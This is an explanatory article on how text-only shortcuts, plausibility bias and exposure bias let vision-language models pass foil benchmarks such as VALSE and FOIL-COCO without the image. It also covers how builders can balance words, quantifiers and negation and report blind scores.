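# Exposure bias and text shortcuts in vision-language benchmarks: how to build and check tests that need the image

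## What a foil test measures and how text alone can pass it

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text together, for example to answer a question about a photograph or judge whether a sentence describes it. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. One common kind of benchmark is the foil test. Each item has an image, a correct caption, and a foil, which is the same caption with a word or phrase changed so that it no longer describes the image. (Many papers call the foil a hard negative.) The model has to tell the caption from the foil. Because the two sentences differ so little, researchers treat success as a sign of visual grounding, which means basing an answer on what the image shows.

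That reading is safe only if the sentences alone don't reveal which one is the foil, and in many published tests they do. The foils are longer than the captions, describe stranger scenes, or contain a word that rarely appears in captions. A model can then pass without using the image.

### One item and two tasks

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) is a foil test covering six linguistic phenomena: existence, plurality, counting, spatial relations, actions and coreference. One plurality item pairs the caption "A small copper vase with some flowers in it" with a foil that replaces "some flowers" with "exactly one flower". Both sentences mention the copper vase, so recognizing it cannot help. The number of flowers should decide the item, and only the photograph shows it.

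A benchmark can present this item as either of two tasks. In the judging task, the model receives the image with one sentence and decides whether the sentence fits, once for the caption and once for the foil. In the choosing task, the model scores how well each sentence matches the image and passes if the caption scores higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items passed in the choosing task. Chance is 50% in both tasks.

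Choosing between a caption and its foil is a more lenient test than judging each sentence singly. A model that accepts nearly every sentence gets about half of its single judgements wrong, but it may still choose correctly by scoring captions slightly above foils. LXMERT, a model from 2019, reached a pairwise accuracy of 78.6% on VALSE's existence items but only 55.8% when it judged the sentences singly. Choosing is also more open to biases unrelated to the image. Whatever the two sentences share cancels out in the comparison, so a slight bias towards one of the phrases that differ is enough to decide the answer.

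To find out how far such preferences go, test builders measure the accuracy of a blind model, which is given only the text of each item. This accuracy is called the blind score. Parcalabescu and colleagues used two early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2, and took the sentence with the lower perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) as each model's choice. GPT-2 scored 51.9% on the plurality items, so the text of items like the vase example reveals little about which sentence is correct. On the spatial relations items, where the foil has a different preposition, GPT-1 scored 77.2%. The best of the five vision-language models in the study scored only 67.7% on those items with the image. Without the blind score, a reader would probably take 67.7% as evidence of a moderate ability to see where things are.

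A blind score near chance shows that a model needs an image to answer, but it may still need to see little of the object in question. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Without any image, the models fell to about chance. The researchers then kept the image and blacked out only the object in question. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" for 90% of the objects, compared with 96% before. The outline of the blacked-out shape may explain part of this, but the model still answered "yes" for 74% when a black box covered the whole region.

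### Shortcut learning

This kind of success is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when position no longer predicts shape, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. No test with the original layout could have revealed this, since classifying by position or by shape gives the same answers there.

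Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a particular learner ends up with. The toy network was fully connected. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely insensitive to position, would not have learned this shortcut from the same pictures.

If a model can pass a foil test without the skill the test is meant to measure, the reason is usually a text shortcut, a regularity in the benchmark's text that lets the model answer without the image.

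### Three reasons why a score may not reflect grounding

The vase item can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

Captions and foils may differ as text. If "exactly one" appeared only in foils, for example, a model could pass every such item by rejecting the sentence that contains the phrase. Parcalabescu and colleagues anticipated this and put such phrases into captions as well. FOIL-COCO, an earlier test that swapped single nouns such as "cat" for "dog", did not avoid the problem, and GPT-2 scores 80.7% on its items without the images. A systematic difference between captions and foils, whether in words, length or likelihood, is a distribution asymmetry. When it arises because foils describe less likely scenes than captions do, it is a plausibility bias.

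A model may answer from world knowledge instead of the image. Vases tend to hold more than one flower, so a model that has learned this from its training text can favour "some flowers" without seeing the photograph. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, give the example of a coffee cup, which is nearly always on top of a table in photographs, so a model can always pick "on top of the table" and usually be right. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, call such shortcuts knowledge-based and distinguish them from statistical ones, which come from regularities in a benchmark's own questions and answers. They report that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without the images. Training a text-only model on MMMU's own items barely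 improved its performance, which suggests that the shortcuts are knowledge-based rather than statistical.

Ordinary knowledge and plausibility bias are hard to separate in foil tests. If the builder makes every foil by moving the cup under the table in the caption, ordinary knowledge about cups becomes a plausibility bias, because the foils as a group describe rarer scenes than the true captions. If the photographs showed the cup under the table as often as on it, this knowledge would no longer help a model pick the true caption without the image, though the model would still have it.

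Test results may also be distorted by exposure bias, which arises when some classes appear far more often than others in a model's training data. In a counting item such as "There are four zebras", the class is the number. Parcalabescu and colleagues use the term "(class) exposure bias" for their counting items. Small numbers are the most frequent in ordinary data, so a model may be more likely to choose "two" than "seven" whatever the picture shows. To separate familiarity from the ability to count, they built one set of counting items with only the numbers 0 to 3, which are all common. In research on text generation, "exposure bias" instead refers to the mismatch between training a model on correct prefixes and having it generate from its own output, as Schmidt (2019) describes in *Generalization in Generation*. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) still uses the term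 in that sense.

Exposure to a concept in training can affect how well a model recognises it, as well as how strongly the model prefers it as an answer. Bordes and colleagues cite research by Udandarao and colleagues in which models did well on concepts that were frequent in their training data and poorly on rare ones. If a model fails on "seven", we can't tell from the score alone whether it favours small numbers or never learned what seven of something looks like.

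### What belongs to the test and what belongs to the model

A distribution asymmetry is a property of the test. Anyone can measure it by counting words in the captions and the foils, without running a vision-language model. The clue it gives is available to every model, whether or not the model uses it. Brown and colleagues likewise describe their own text-only probe as an audit of the data, not of a model.

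Exposure bias depends on the model as well. If a test has "four" as the true number and "six" as the false one exactly as often as the reverse, the text gives no clue to the right answer. A model that saw "four" more often in training may still favor it, which helps on half of the items and hurts on the other half. A model trained on other data may favor "six" or have almost no preference. When the test is not balanced, the same model's preference for common numbers raises its score if those numbers are mostly in captions and lowers it if they are mostly in foils.

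A model can exaggerate the proportions in its training data. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) shows that one leading model of the time, when answering questions starting with "How many", leaned towards the common numbers even more strongly than the training set did. A builder therefore can't work out the size of the bias from the training frequencies alone.

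World knowledge falls somewhere in between. The fact that cups stand on tables holds for everyone, but a model can use it only if it has learned it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, accept that background knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but find learned irregularities in a dataset harder to defend. The distinction matters less for a test of visual grounding, because a model can use either one without looking at the image.

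### How researchers found the problem

Researchers have reported blind baselines, which answer without the image, since the first large datasets. *VQA* (Antol et al., 2015) introduced the first visual question answering (VQA) dataset, with 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs. The best model answered 57.75% of the questions correctly when given both question and image, and a version given only the question reached 50.39%. Answering "yes" to everything gave 29.66%. On yes/no questions, adding the image raised accuracy only from 78.41% to 80.50%.

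They also asked people to answer without the picture. On yes/no questions, people scored 67.60%, well below the question-only model, though on a slightly different part of the test set. The people surely knew more about the world than a small network from 2015 did, but they lacked practice with this dataset's patterns, which is most likely why the network scored higher.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes some of those habits. The answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and answering "yes" without looking at the image scores 87% on questions that begin "Do you see a". This is partly because the question writers could see the photograph, and people rarely ask about a clock tower unless they can see one.

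Natural language inference, a task with no images, has the same problem. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a large dataset for this task, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their wording. When asked for a contradiction, they tended to use "nobody" or "never", or to write "cat" because so many of the premises described dogs. When asked for something that might be true, they tended to add a purpose and write longer sentences. People who write foils have a similar task and can leave similar clues.

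Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The relative gains were largest where people had written the hypotheses, but the model also did well on one automatically built dataset, so templates don't prevent a model from succeeding on the hypothesis alone.

A blind score can show that a test is passable from text alone, but not that a given model passed it that way. Gururangan and colleagues came closer to showing the latter by splitting the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had been right, then running three strong models that received both sentences. These models scored 92% to 93% on the items the classifier had got right and 69% to 73% on the rest. The gap suggests that they relied on the same clues as the classifier, although the second group may simply contain harder items. A chance-level blind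 score doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an SNLI variant in which the correct label replaces each premise. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance on it, but a model with the full input can solve it by reading off the label.

The problem persists with stronger models. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. That ratio is not corrected for lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the text gave away. On video benchmarks, *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that language models with no visual input answer about 39% to 45% of the questions correctly. A benchmark can depend much more on visual input. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning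 tasks, GPT-6-astra scores 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Most of those tasks require a free-form answer, which is hard to guess, whereas random guessing on a foil test gets half of the items right.

### The order of work

Most of the work on a foil test comes before any model runs. The builder first chooses replacement words that appear about as often in captions as in foils, taking special care with quantifiers and negation, which can easily reveal which text is the foil. The builder then balances the classes so that a model can't score better by preferring common numbers. After that, human judges are needed to check that each foil is both plausible and false. VALSE kept an item only if at least two of three annotators picked the caption and rejected the foil, and 87.7% of the candidates passed.

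The builder next runs the draft through models that can't see the image, starting with ordinary language models. A text-only probe trained on the test's own items follows, because training exposes regularities that a model not trained on them misses. The builder then needs to remove or redesign any items that the text still gives away, for instance by adding a second image for which the foil is the true sentence. Removal comes this late because it can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a clue. Finally, the builder scores the models with and without the image and publishes both scores.

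## Choosing replacement words so that no word marks the foil

When a builder changes one word in each caption to make a foil, each replacement may look harmless in its own item. Over thousands of items, however, some words can end up mostly in foils and reveal which captions are foils. This happened in FOIL-COCO, despite precautions against it.

### The construction of FOIL-COCO

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, started from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with at least five human-written captions each. Annotators had also labelled the objects in the photographs with 91 categories, such as dog or bicycle, grouped into 11 supercategories, such as animal or vehicle. Shekhar and colleagues built their dataset in four steps.

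1. The researchers paired each category name with the other names in its supercategory, so that "bicycle" could become "motorcycle" or "car". They left out names of more than one word, such as "traffic light". This gave 73 words and 472 pairs, where "bicycle" to "car" and "car" to "bicycle" count separately.
2. They divided the pairs at random, using 256 to make the training foils and 216 to make the test foils. No pair served in both, so a model could not succeed on the test by memorizing replacements from training.
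3. They replaced a noun only if more than one caption of the photograph contained it, which suggests that the object is easy to see. The new noun had to name an object that annotators had not labelled in the photograph. Over three million foils met these conditions.
4. They kept only the hardest foils. To find them, they ran Neuraltalk, a captioning model that had learned from the original captions, and selected the foils to which it gave the highest probability for the photograph.

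The result was 297,268 items, each with a photograph, a caption and a foil. Of these, 197,788 were for training and 99,480 for testing.

To check for text shortcuts, Shekhar and colleagues trained a blind model, an LSTM, which is a neural network that processes a sentence word by word. It scored 55.62% in the judging task, a little above chance. It accepted 86.20% of the captions but recognized only 25.04% of the foils, so it labeled about four in five sentences as correct. The researchers concluded that language bias was minimal. The best model with access to the photographs scored 64.14%, and the majority vote of three people scored 92.89%.

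### The "defoiling"

A year later, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained an even simpler blind model in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*. A small neural network classified each sentence as caption or foil from a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order. The model scored 89.33% and did about equally well on captions and foils.

Adding image features from a convolutional network did not improve the score, which was 88.42%. Adding the annotators' count of each object in the photograph instead raised it to 96.45%, which is higher than the human score. These counts nearly reveal the answer, because step 3 guarantees that the foil noun names an object with a count of zero. But counts from an automatic object detector also raised the score, to 95.14%, so the photographs did contain useful information that the convolutional features failed to supply in a usable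 form.

Madhyastha and colleagues then used a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. In the foil "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", the swapped-in word, "ball", contributed most. The foiled word was the strongest cue in 96.56% of cases across the whole test set.

The gap between the two blind scores, 55.62% and 89.33%, is too large to attribute to the type of model, since Madhyastha and colleagues also trained a text-only LSTM, which scored 85.07%. The data may have changed between the two papers, because they count 75,278 foils in the noun test set, whereas the original paper has 99,480. Madhyastha and colleagues report that Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias and were working on a fix.

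Researchers still use the benchmark and its method. *DISCODE* (2025) presents an image-captioning metric that reaches 98.2% on FOIL, and *BEiTScore* (2026) reports results on nocaps-FOIL, which applies the same noun replacement to a wider range of objects. Such scores are hard to interpret without a blind score for comparison, because GPT-2 does so well on FOIL items from the text alone.

### Why separate word pairs did not help

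Step 2 put different word pairs in the training and test sets, but the sets still shared most of their replacement words. The training foils used 70 of the 73 words and the test foils used 71, so at least 68 words served as foils in both. If "dog" becomes "cat" in training and "bird" becomes "cat" in the test, the pairs are different, but "cat" marks the foil both times. A bag-of-words model's input doesn't include the word that "cat" replaced. The model only needs to learn whether "cat" occurs more often in foils than in captions, and that pattern carries over to the test.

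The words were probably unevenly distributed even before the split because of how the foils were constructed, though this is an inference. A noun's frequency in captions depends on what people photograph and mention, while its frequency in foils depends on which nouns it can replace, and no noun can replace itself. Suppose a supercategory has only two words, and one of them accounts for 90% of the captions. Each caption becomes a foil by switching to the other word, so the shares are reversed in the foils, and a model can get 90% right by treating the word that is rarer in captions as a sign of a foil. In larger supercategories the reversal is less complete, but common words still tend to have a smaller share of the foils than of the captions, and rare words a larger one.

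Step 4 could not correct this imbalance because Neuraltalk compared only the candidate foils for each photograph. The most probable foil for a photograph can still contain a noun that is far too common among the foils as a whole. Selecting by probability may even have made the imbalance worse by repeatedly choosing the same few nouns.

### The best score a blind model can reach

A builder can work out from the word shares alone how much a set of replacement words gives away. Suppose that a model judges single sentences, that half of them are foils, and that each contains exactly one word from the replacement list. If the model sees only that word, its best strategy is to answer "foil" when the word has a larger share among foils and "caption" when it has a larger share among captions. Its accuracy is then

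best blind accuracy = (1 + total variation distance) / 2

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Here, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's share in foils and its share in captions. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if captions and foils have no word in common. The best classifier's error rate is one half minus half this distance, a standard result stated in *Mimic and Classify* (2018), a paper on statistical independence tests.

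Suppose the list has three words, "horse", "cat" and "dog", which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the foils and 20%, 30% and 50% of the captions. The differences are 30, 0 and 30 points, so the distance is 0.30 and the best blind accuracy is 65%. Counting sentences gives the same result. Among 100 foils and 100 captions, 70 sentences contain "horse", and answering "foil" is right for 50 of them. Another 70 contain "dog", and answering "caption" is right for 50 of them. "Cat" gives no information, so either answer is right for 30 of its 60 sentences. The total is 130 correct answers out of 200, or 65%.

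The formula also works in reverse. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that the distance is at least twice any classifier's accuracy, minus one. The bag-of-words model's accuracy of 89.33% therefore puts the distance between FOIL-COCO's captions and foils at about 0.79 or more, while the original LSTM's 55.62% puts it at 0.11 or more. A low blind score can't show that the bias is small, because a better blind model might score higher.

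### Matching word frequencies

The most direct remedy is to make every replacement word as common in foils as in captions. In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) describe reaching this remedy by trial and error. They generated millions of captions and foils from scene graphs, which are structured records of an image's objects and their attributes and relations. After each change to the method, they trained a language model to tell captions from foils without the image.

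Dönmez and colleagues first took replacement words from anywhere in the same scene. This produced foils like "the table is sleeping", and the language model scored about 70%. They then allowed only words that occur with the neighbouring words elsewhere in the data, which lowered the score to about 66%. But they still chose among the permitted words with equal probability. "To the left of" and "to the right of" are by far the most common relations in the captions, so rare relations appeared more often in foils than in captions and became a sign of a foil. When they drew replacements in proportion to their frequency in the captions, the score fell to about 58%.

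Drawing in proportion doesn't produce an exact match, again because a word cannot replace itself. In the example with three animals, "dog" appears in 50% of the captions but would appear in only about 34% of the foils. If a word appears in more than half of the captions, no method of drawing replacements can produce a match. For example, if "dog" appears in 60% of the captions, only the foils made from the other 40% can contain it. The builder then has to discard some of the "dog" captions before making any foils.

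Parcalabescu and colleagues took both the original verbs and the replacements in their action items from a single list of 504 verbs. A language model suggested replacements that fit the sentence, and they rejected any verb that was not on the list, since it would have appeared only in foils. They also aimed for similar verb frequencies in the original sentences and the foils.

Their own measurements show that this is hard. They compared the word frequencies of captions and foils using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in their version is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. The verbs score 0.471, slightly worse than the 0.425 of their FOIL-COCO sample. Part of the verbs' divergence is probably chance, because the items involve 262 different verbs and most can appear only a few times. A builder can find out how much is chance by randomly swapping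 the labels "caption" and "foil" within each item and measuring the divergence again. If many of these random swaps give values as high as the real one, the counts are no evidence of a skew.

### Replacing in both directions

Using each word pair in both directions balances the words only if both directions are equally frequent. *Vision and Language Integration*, a follow-up paper by Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues on the FOIL-COCO team, extended the method to other parts of speech. They replaced "push" with "pull" and vice versa, and accepted a pair only if both words occurred in the original captions. This ruled out foil words that captions never contain. Even so, their blind model scored 77.90% on verbs, 83.10% on adjectives and 70.88% on prepositions.

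The researchers attribute these scores to language bias that they could not filter out, because the filters they had used for nouns would have left too few items. Unequal word counts are probably part of that bias. In one of their items, "a narrow room" becomes "a broad room". If captions contain "narrow" ten times as often as "broad", swapping the two words wherever they occur yields ten foils with "broad" for each foil with "narrow", so "broad" still signals a foil even though the words are swapped in both directions.

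To balance the prepositions, Parcalabescu and colleagues tried to pair each item with one that had the opposite replacement. If "on" became "under" in one item, "under" became "on" in the other. They did not always find a match, but the divergence was only 0.083. It rose to 0.114 after human judges removed faulty items, presumably because the judges sometimes rejected only one item of a pair. The builder therefore needs to count the words again after each round of removals.

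Swapping each pair of words equally often in both directions prevents a shortcut that matching word counts alone can leave open. Suppose a test always changes "on" to "under", "under" to "beside", and "beside" to "on", each in a third of the items. Every preposition then appears equally often in captions and foils, so a model that judges single sentences can't use the prepositions to tell them apart. In the choosing task, however, the model sees both sentences. If it has trained on such items, it can learn which preposition is correct in each pair and answer every item without the image. If "on" replaces "under" exactly as often as "under" replaces "on", each is correct half of the time, and the model can't learn such a rule. Equal numbers in both directions also make the word counts match.

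If the benchmark has a training set, both directions of a pair should be in the same split. FOIL-COCO's 472 pairs were one-directional, and the random split could put "zebra" to "giraffe" in the training set and "giraffe" to "zebra" in the test set. A blind model that had learned to distrust "giraffe" would be wrong about the test captions that contain it, and its lower score would make the test look less biased than it is.

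### Reusing the same words

The builder can avoid the counting problem by making the foil from the caption's own words. In another set of items, Parcalabescu and colleagues swapped the participants of an action, so that "A man shouts at a woman" became "A woman shouts at a man". A bag-of-words model receives the same input for both sentences, so it cannot do better than chance. The researchers report a divergence of exactly 0 for these items.

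However, that figure covers only the exchanged words, and the rest of the sentence can still change. In their printed examples, "The people unveil the prize" has the foil "A prize unveils people", and "A baby drools over clothing" has the foil "A clothing drools over the baby". The articles differ in both pairs, and the verb ending also differs in the first. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but if software writes one or both sentences, it is worth counting every word, including articles and endings.

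Swaps also suit only some sentences. They test whether a model can tell who did what to whom, but not whether it can tell a dog from a cat. Many swaps produce absurd foils such as "a ball throws a tennis player", which a language model can reject without knowing anything about the test.

### What matched word counts leave open

The table below compares the four sets of items that Parcalabescu and colleagues measured. The divergence is the value after human validation, and the last column shows how often GPT-2 preferred the caption without seeing the image.

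| Items | Control on the replacement words | Divergence | GPT-2, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL-COCO nouns | Separate pairs for training and test | 0.425 | 80.7% |
| Verbs | One shared list, similar frequencies | 0.471 | 66.8% |
| Prepositions | Both directions | 0.114 | 75.0% |
| Exchanged participants | Same words | 0.000 | 76.9% |

The two sets with the best-matched words have higher blind scores than the verb set. GPT-2 was not trained on these items, so it could not have learned which words were more frequent in the foils. Its scores must come from how the words fit together.

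Two invented items show how this can happen while all the counts match. One has the caption "The cup is on the table" and the foil "The cup is under the table". The other has the caption "The boat is under the bridge" and the foil "The boat is on the bridge". In a test with equal numbers of both, every word is equally common in captions and foils, and "on" and "under" replace each other equally often. But "on" appears with "table" only in captions and with "bridge" only in foils, while the reverse is true of "under", so a model that uses both words can classify every sentence correctly. The formula for the best blind accuracy still holds, but the distance must now be calculated over whole sentences instead of single words. This distance is never smaller than the single-word distance, and here it is 1 instead of 0.

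Dönmez and colleagues found the same limit. After they matched the frequencies and further restricted the replacements, their language model still scored 57.6% overall and 65.5% on captions that state a number of objects. They point out that a photo collection may show a man eating pizza and a woman eating pasta but never the reverse, even though the reverse is not unusual. A foil in which the man eats pasta then contains a combination that appears in no caption.

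A builder can't balance all such combinations by counting. Just 38 prepositions and 73 nouns form 2,774 pairs, about five times the number of preposition items that Parcalabescu and colleagues had. Later builders have therefore used models that process the whole sentence. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose builders kept only foils that a language model rated about as likely as the caption. Some text-only bias could remain, so they balanced the items further using three text-only models.

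## Using quantifiers and negation without giving the answer away

Benchmark builders can match the frequencies of nouns and verbs between correct captions and foils because ordinary captions already contain plenty of both. Quantifiers and negation are harder to match because people describing a photograph rarely write "exactly one flower" or "no toaster". Builders have to add such phrases, and if they add them only to the foils, a model can identify the foils without the image.

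### When the foil is still true

Changing "some flowers" to "a flower" in a caption about a vase doesn't make the caption false, because a vase with five flowers also has a flower in it. Parcalabescu and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote foils for VALSE's plurality items. Writing "exactly one flower" does make the caption false, but a model could then recognize the foil from that phrase, without the image.

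To avoid this, the researchers chose two singular quantifiers, "exactly one" and "a single", and two plural ones, "some" and "a number of", and inserted one into every caption and foil. A caption about several flowers gets a plural quantifier and its foil a singular one, and the reverse applies to a caption about one flower. They made 500 candidates in each direction, and 851 of the 1,000 passed the human check.

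The symmetric insertion prevents a text shortcut in the same 1,000 candidates. Suppose that only the 500 plural-to-singular foils contained "exactly one", and that the other 500 items had a caption with "a flower" and a foil with "some flowers". A blind rule that rejects any sentence with "exactly one", and guesses if neither sentence has it, would get all 500 plural-to-singular items right and about 250 of the others, or 75% in total. A blind model trained on such items could also learn that the singular sentence is the caption whenever neither sentence has "exactly one", and would then get all 1,000 right.

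With symmetric insertion, a singular quantifier appears in 500 foils and 500 captions. A rule that always rejects the text with the singular quantifier therefore scores 50%.

As with prepositions, the balance should also hold for each pair of phrases. Two singular quantifiers, two plural ones and two directions make eight combinations, so each combination should have about 125 of the 1,000 candidates.

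### Nouns that give the number away

Even when quantifiers are balanced, the noun can predict which one is correct. A test might have 100 items about wedding cakes and 100 about skis. One cake appears in 90 of the cake photographs, and several appear in the other 10. Several skis appear in 90 of the ski photographs, and one appears in the other 10. After symmetric insertion, 100 captions have a singular quantifier and 100 have a plural one. The foils are split the same way, so a rule based only on the quantifier scores 50%. But a blind model that always chooses one cake and several skis gets 180 items right, or 90%.

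The builder can remove this clue by balancing the directions separately for each noun. Here that means keeping 10 items of each kind, only 40 of the 200. The builder would discard fewer items by starting with nouns such as "dog" or "cup", which probably appear alone about as often as in groups.

Parcalabescu and colleagues balanced the directions over the whole set. They could hardly have balanced them for each noun, because the captions and foils in the 851 items involve 704 different words or phrases. The divergence between captions and foils is 0.766, far above the 0.114 for prepositions. Much of this divergence probably comes from small counts, as with the verbs.

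The rest of the sentence can also suggest a number. One foil has "a single person riding some motorbikes", which a reader can reject without the photograph. In another item, the correct caption has two young men playing frisbee "on a number of sports fields", and the foil puts them on exactly one field, which is more likely. A blind model would probably get the motorbike item right and the frisbee item wrong, so these clues can partly cancel out.

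### Putting "no" into half of the captions

VALSE's existence items handle negation in a similar way. They come from Visual7W, a dataset of questions and answers about photographs. If the answer to "How many animals are shown?" is 0, the caption is "There are no animals shown" and the foil is "There are animals shown". If the answer is 1 or more, the two sentences change places. The answer is 0 for half of the items.

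*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) reports that 505 items remained after human validation, 256 with the negation in the caption and 249 with it in the foil. A model that rejects every sentence with "no" therefore scores 49.3%. Because "no" also makes a sentence one word longer, the paper adds "some" to the affirmative sentence ("There are some animals shown") so that a general preference for short sentences doesn't favor affirmative ones.

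*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves out negation. Two earlier benchmarks had made foils by adding "no" or "not" to a caption, which can produce sentences like "A red fire not hydrant on a city sidewalk". Hsieh and colleagues argue that the keyword reveals such foils even when they are fluent, and call the problem "irreducible".

Their reason is sound for the kind of test they were building. The captions are descriptions that people wrote for COCO photographs, and only the foils are new. People seldom mention what is absent when they describe a photograph, so "no" would appear almost entirely in foils. Removing items could not restore the balance, because too few captions would contain "no". VALSE avoids the problem by using software to write both the caption and the foil, but the resulting sentences are stiff and cover only whether something is present. The clue is therefore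 unavoidable only if the builder leaves the captions as people wrote them.

### Yes and no as answers

VALSE's coreference items test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Each item has a description, a question with a pronoun, and an answer. In one, the description mentions a skateboarding man, the question is "Does he wear a helmet?" and the answer is "No". The foil changes the answer to "Yes". Parcalabescu and colleagues did not replace the pronoun instead, because asking whether "she" wears a helmet would make the text incoherent and easy to reject.

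Half of the answers are "yes" and half are "no", so always giving the same answer scores 50%. A question can still suggest its own answer, as in one item that describes an adult and a young giraffe near a fence and asks whether this looks like a zoo. The yes/no format also makes failures harder to interpret, because a model may understand the pronoun and still mishandle "yes" and "no".

### Blind scores after balancing

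In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) repeated VALSE's blind test with a larger language model, LLaMA2-13B. They compared the two sentences of each item by average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and, separately, by the sum over all tokens, which favours shorter sentences. The GPT scores are comparable to the per-token version because they use perplexity, which also averages over tokens.

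The last two columns give pairwise accuracy with the image. CLIP scores how well an image and a text match, and ViLBERT 12-in-1 is a 2020 model trained on twelve vision-and-language tasks.

| VALSE items | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-13B, per token | LLaMA2-13B, summed | CLIP, with image | 12-in-1, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (851) | 53.1% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 52.6% | 56.2% | 72.4% |
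| Existence (505) | 61.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 49.4% | 66.9% | 95.6% |
| Coreference, standard (708) | 45.6% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 52.1% | 75.7% |
| Coreference, clean (104) | 45.2% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 49.7% | 69.2% |

None of the language models clearly beats guessing on plurality; guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of cases. Udandarao and colleagues also trained a small model on caption text alone and then fine-tuned it on COCO captions, the source of these items. It scored 56.2%, the same as CLIP scored with the images. The text therefore still seems to contain weak clues that a model can use after training on COCO captions.

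The existence items are less well protected against text shortcuts. Three of the four blind scores are above the range expected from guessing (about 46% to 54%), although "no" is almost equally common in captions and foils. The clue must come from how "no" combines with the other words. The cause may be the same habit as in the first VQA dataset, where people mostly asked about things they could see. LLaMA's advantage disappears when its score is summed instead of averaged. Its accuracy is then 49.4%, about what it would get by always choosing the shorter sentence.

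These results also make CLIP's 66.9% less impressive, since it is only about five points above the best blind score. 12-in-1 beats that blind score by more than 30 points, so it must be using the photographs.

The coreference scores are a good reason to repeat the blind test with newer language models. The text seemed to give little away when tested with GPT-1 and GPT-2, but LLaMA2-13B beats CLIP on both sets without seeing an image. Its two scoring methods give identical results, as expected if "yes" and "no" are each one token long. The clean set, which avoids dialogues that some models had trained on, has only 104 items, so the 65.3% score on it is a rough estimate.

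### How newer tests balance negation

*Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) distinguishes presence-based negation, which falsely says that an object in the image is absent, from absence-based negation, which correctly says that a plausible object is absent. If a test uses only presence-based negation, every sentence with "no" is a foil.

The paper classifies CC-Neg, a large set of negated captions, as a presence-based benchmark. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that ConCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on CC-Neg, scores 99.70% on CC-Neg but only about 25.7% on four-option questions from another benchmark, NegBench, where chance is 25%.

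Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, introduced NegBench and investigated why models fail at negation. They found that ConCLIP represents negated captions in nearly the same way whichever object is negated. Such a model can avoid negated captions as a group, but it can't tell "no dog" from "no cat".

Each answer option in NegBench states that an object is present, that one is absent, or that one is present and another is absent. Each type can be true or false. A language model then rephrases the sentences so that they don't all follow the same templates. In 67% of the questions, the correct option contains a negation. This doesn't help identify the correct option if about 67% of the wrong options contain one too, which a benchmark builder can check by counting.

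Options can also help rule each other out. Suppose a question offers "a cat but no dog", "a dog but no cat", "a cat" and "no dog", and only one option is correct. The answer can't be "a cat but no dog", because "a cat" and "no dog" would then be true as well. A blind model that uses this can guess among three options instead of four.

With this design, a model that ignores "no" does worse than chance on some questions, which makes the fault visible. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) splits CLIP's results on NegBench's COCO questions by type of correct answer. CLIP scores 69.1% when the correct option contains only affirmation, 39.3% when it contains both affirmation and negation, and 6.8% when it contains only negation. In one example, CLIP chooses the statement that there is no tennis racket over the correct statement that there is no car. The overall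 accuracy of about 39% doesn't show this pattern, so scores should be broken down by answer type.

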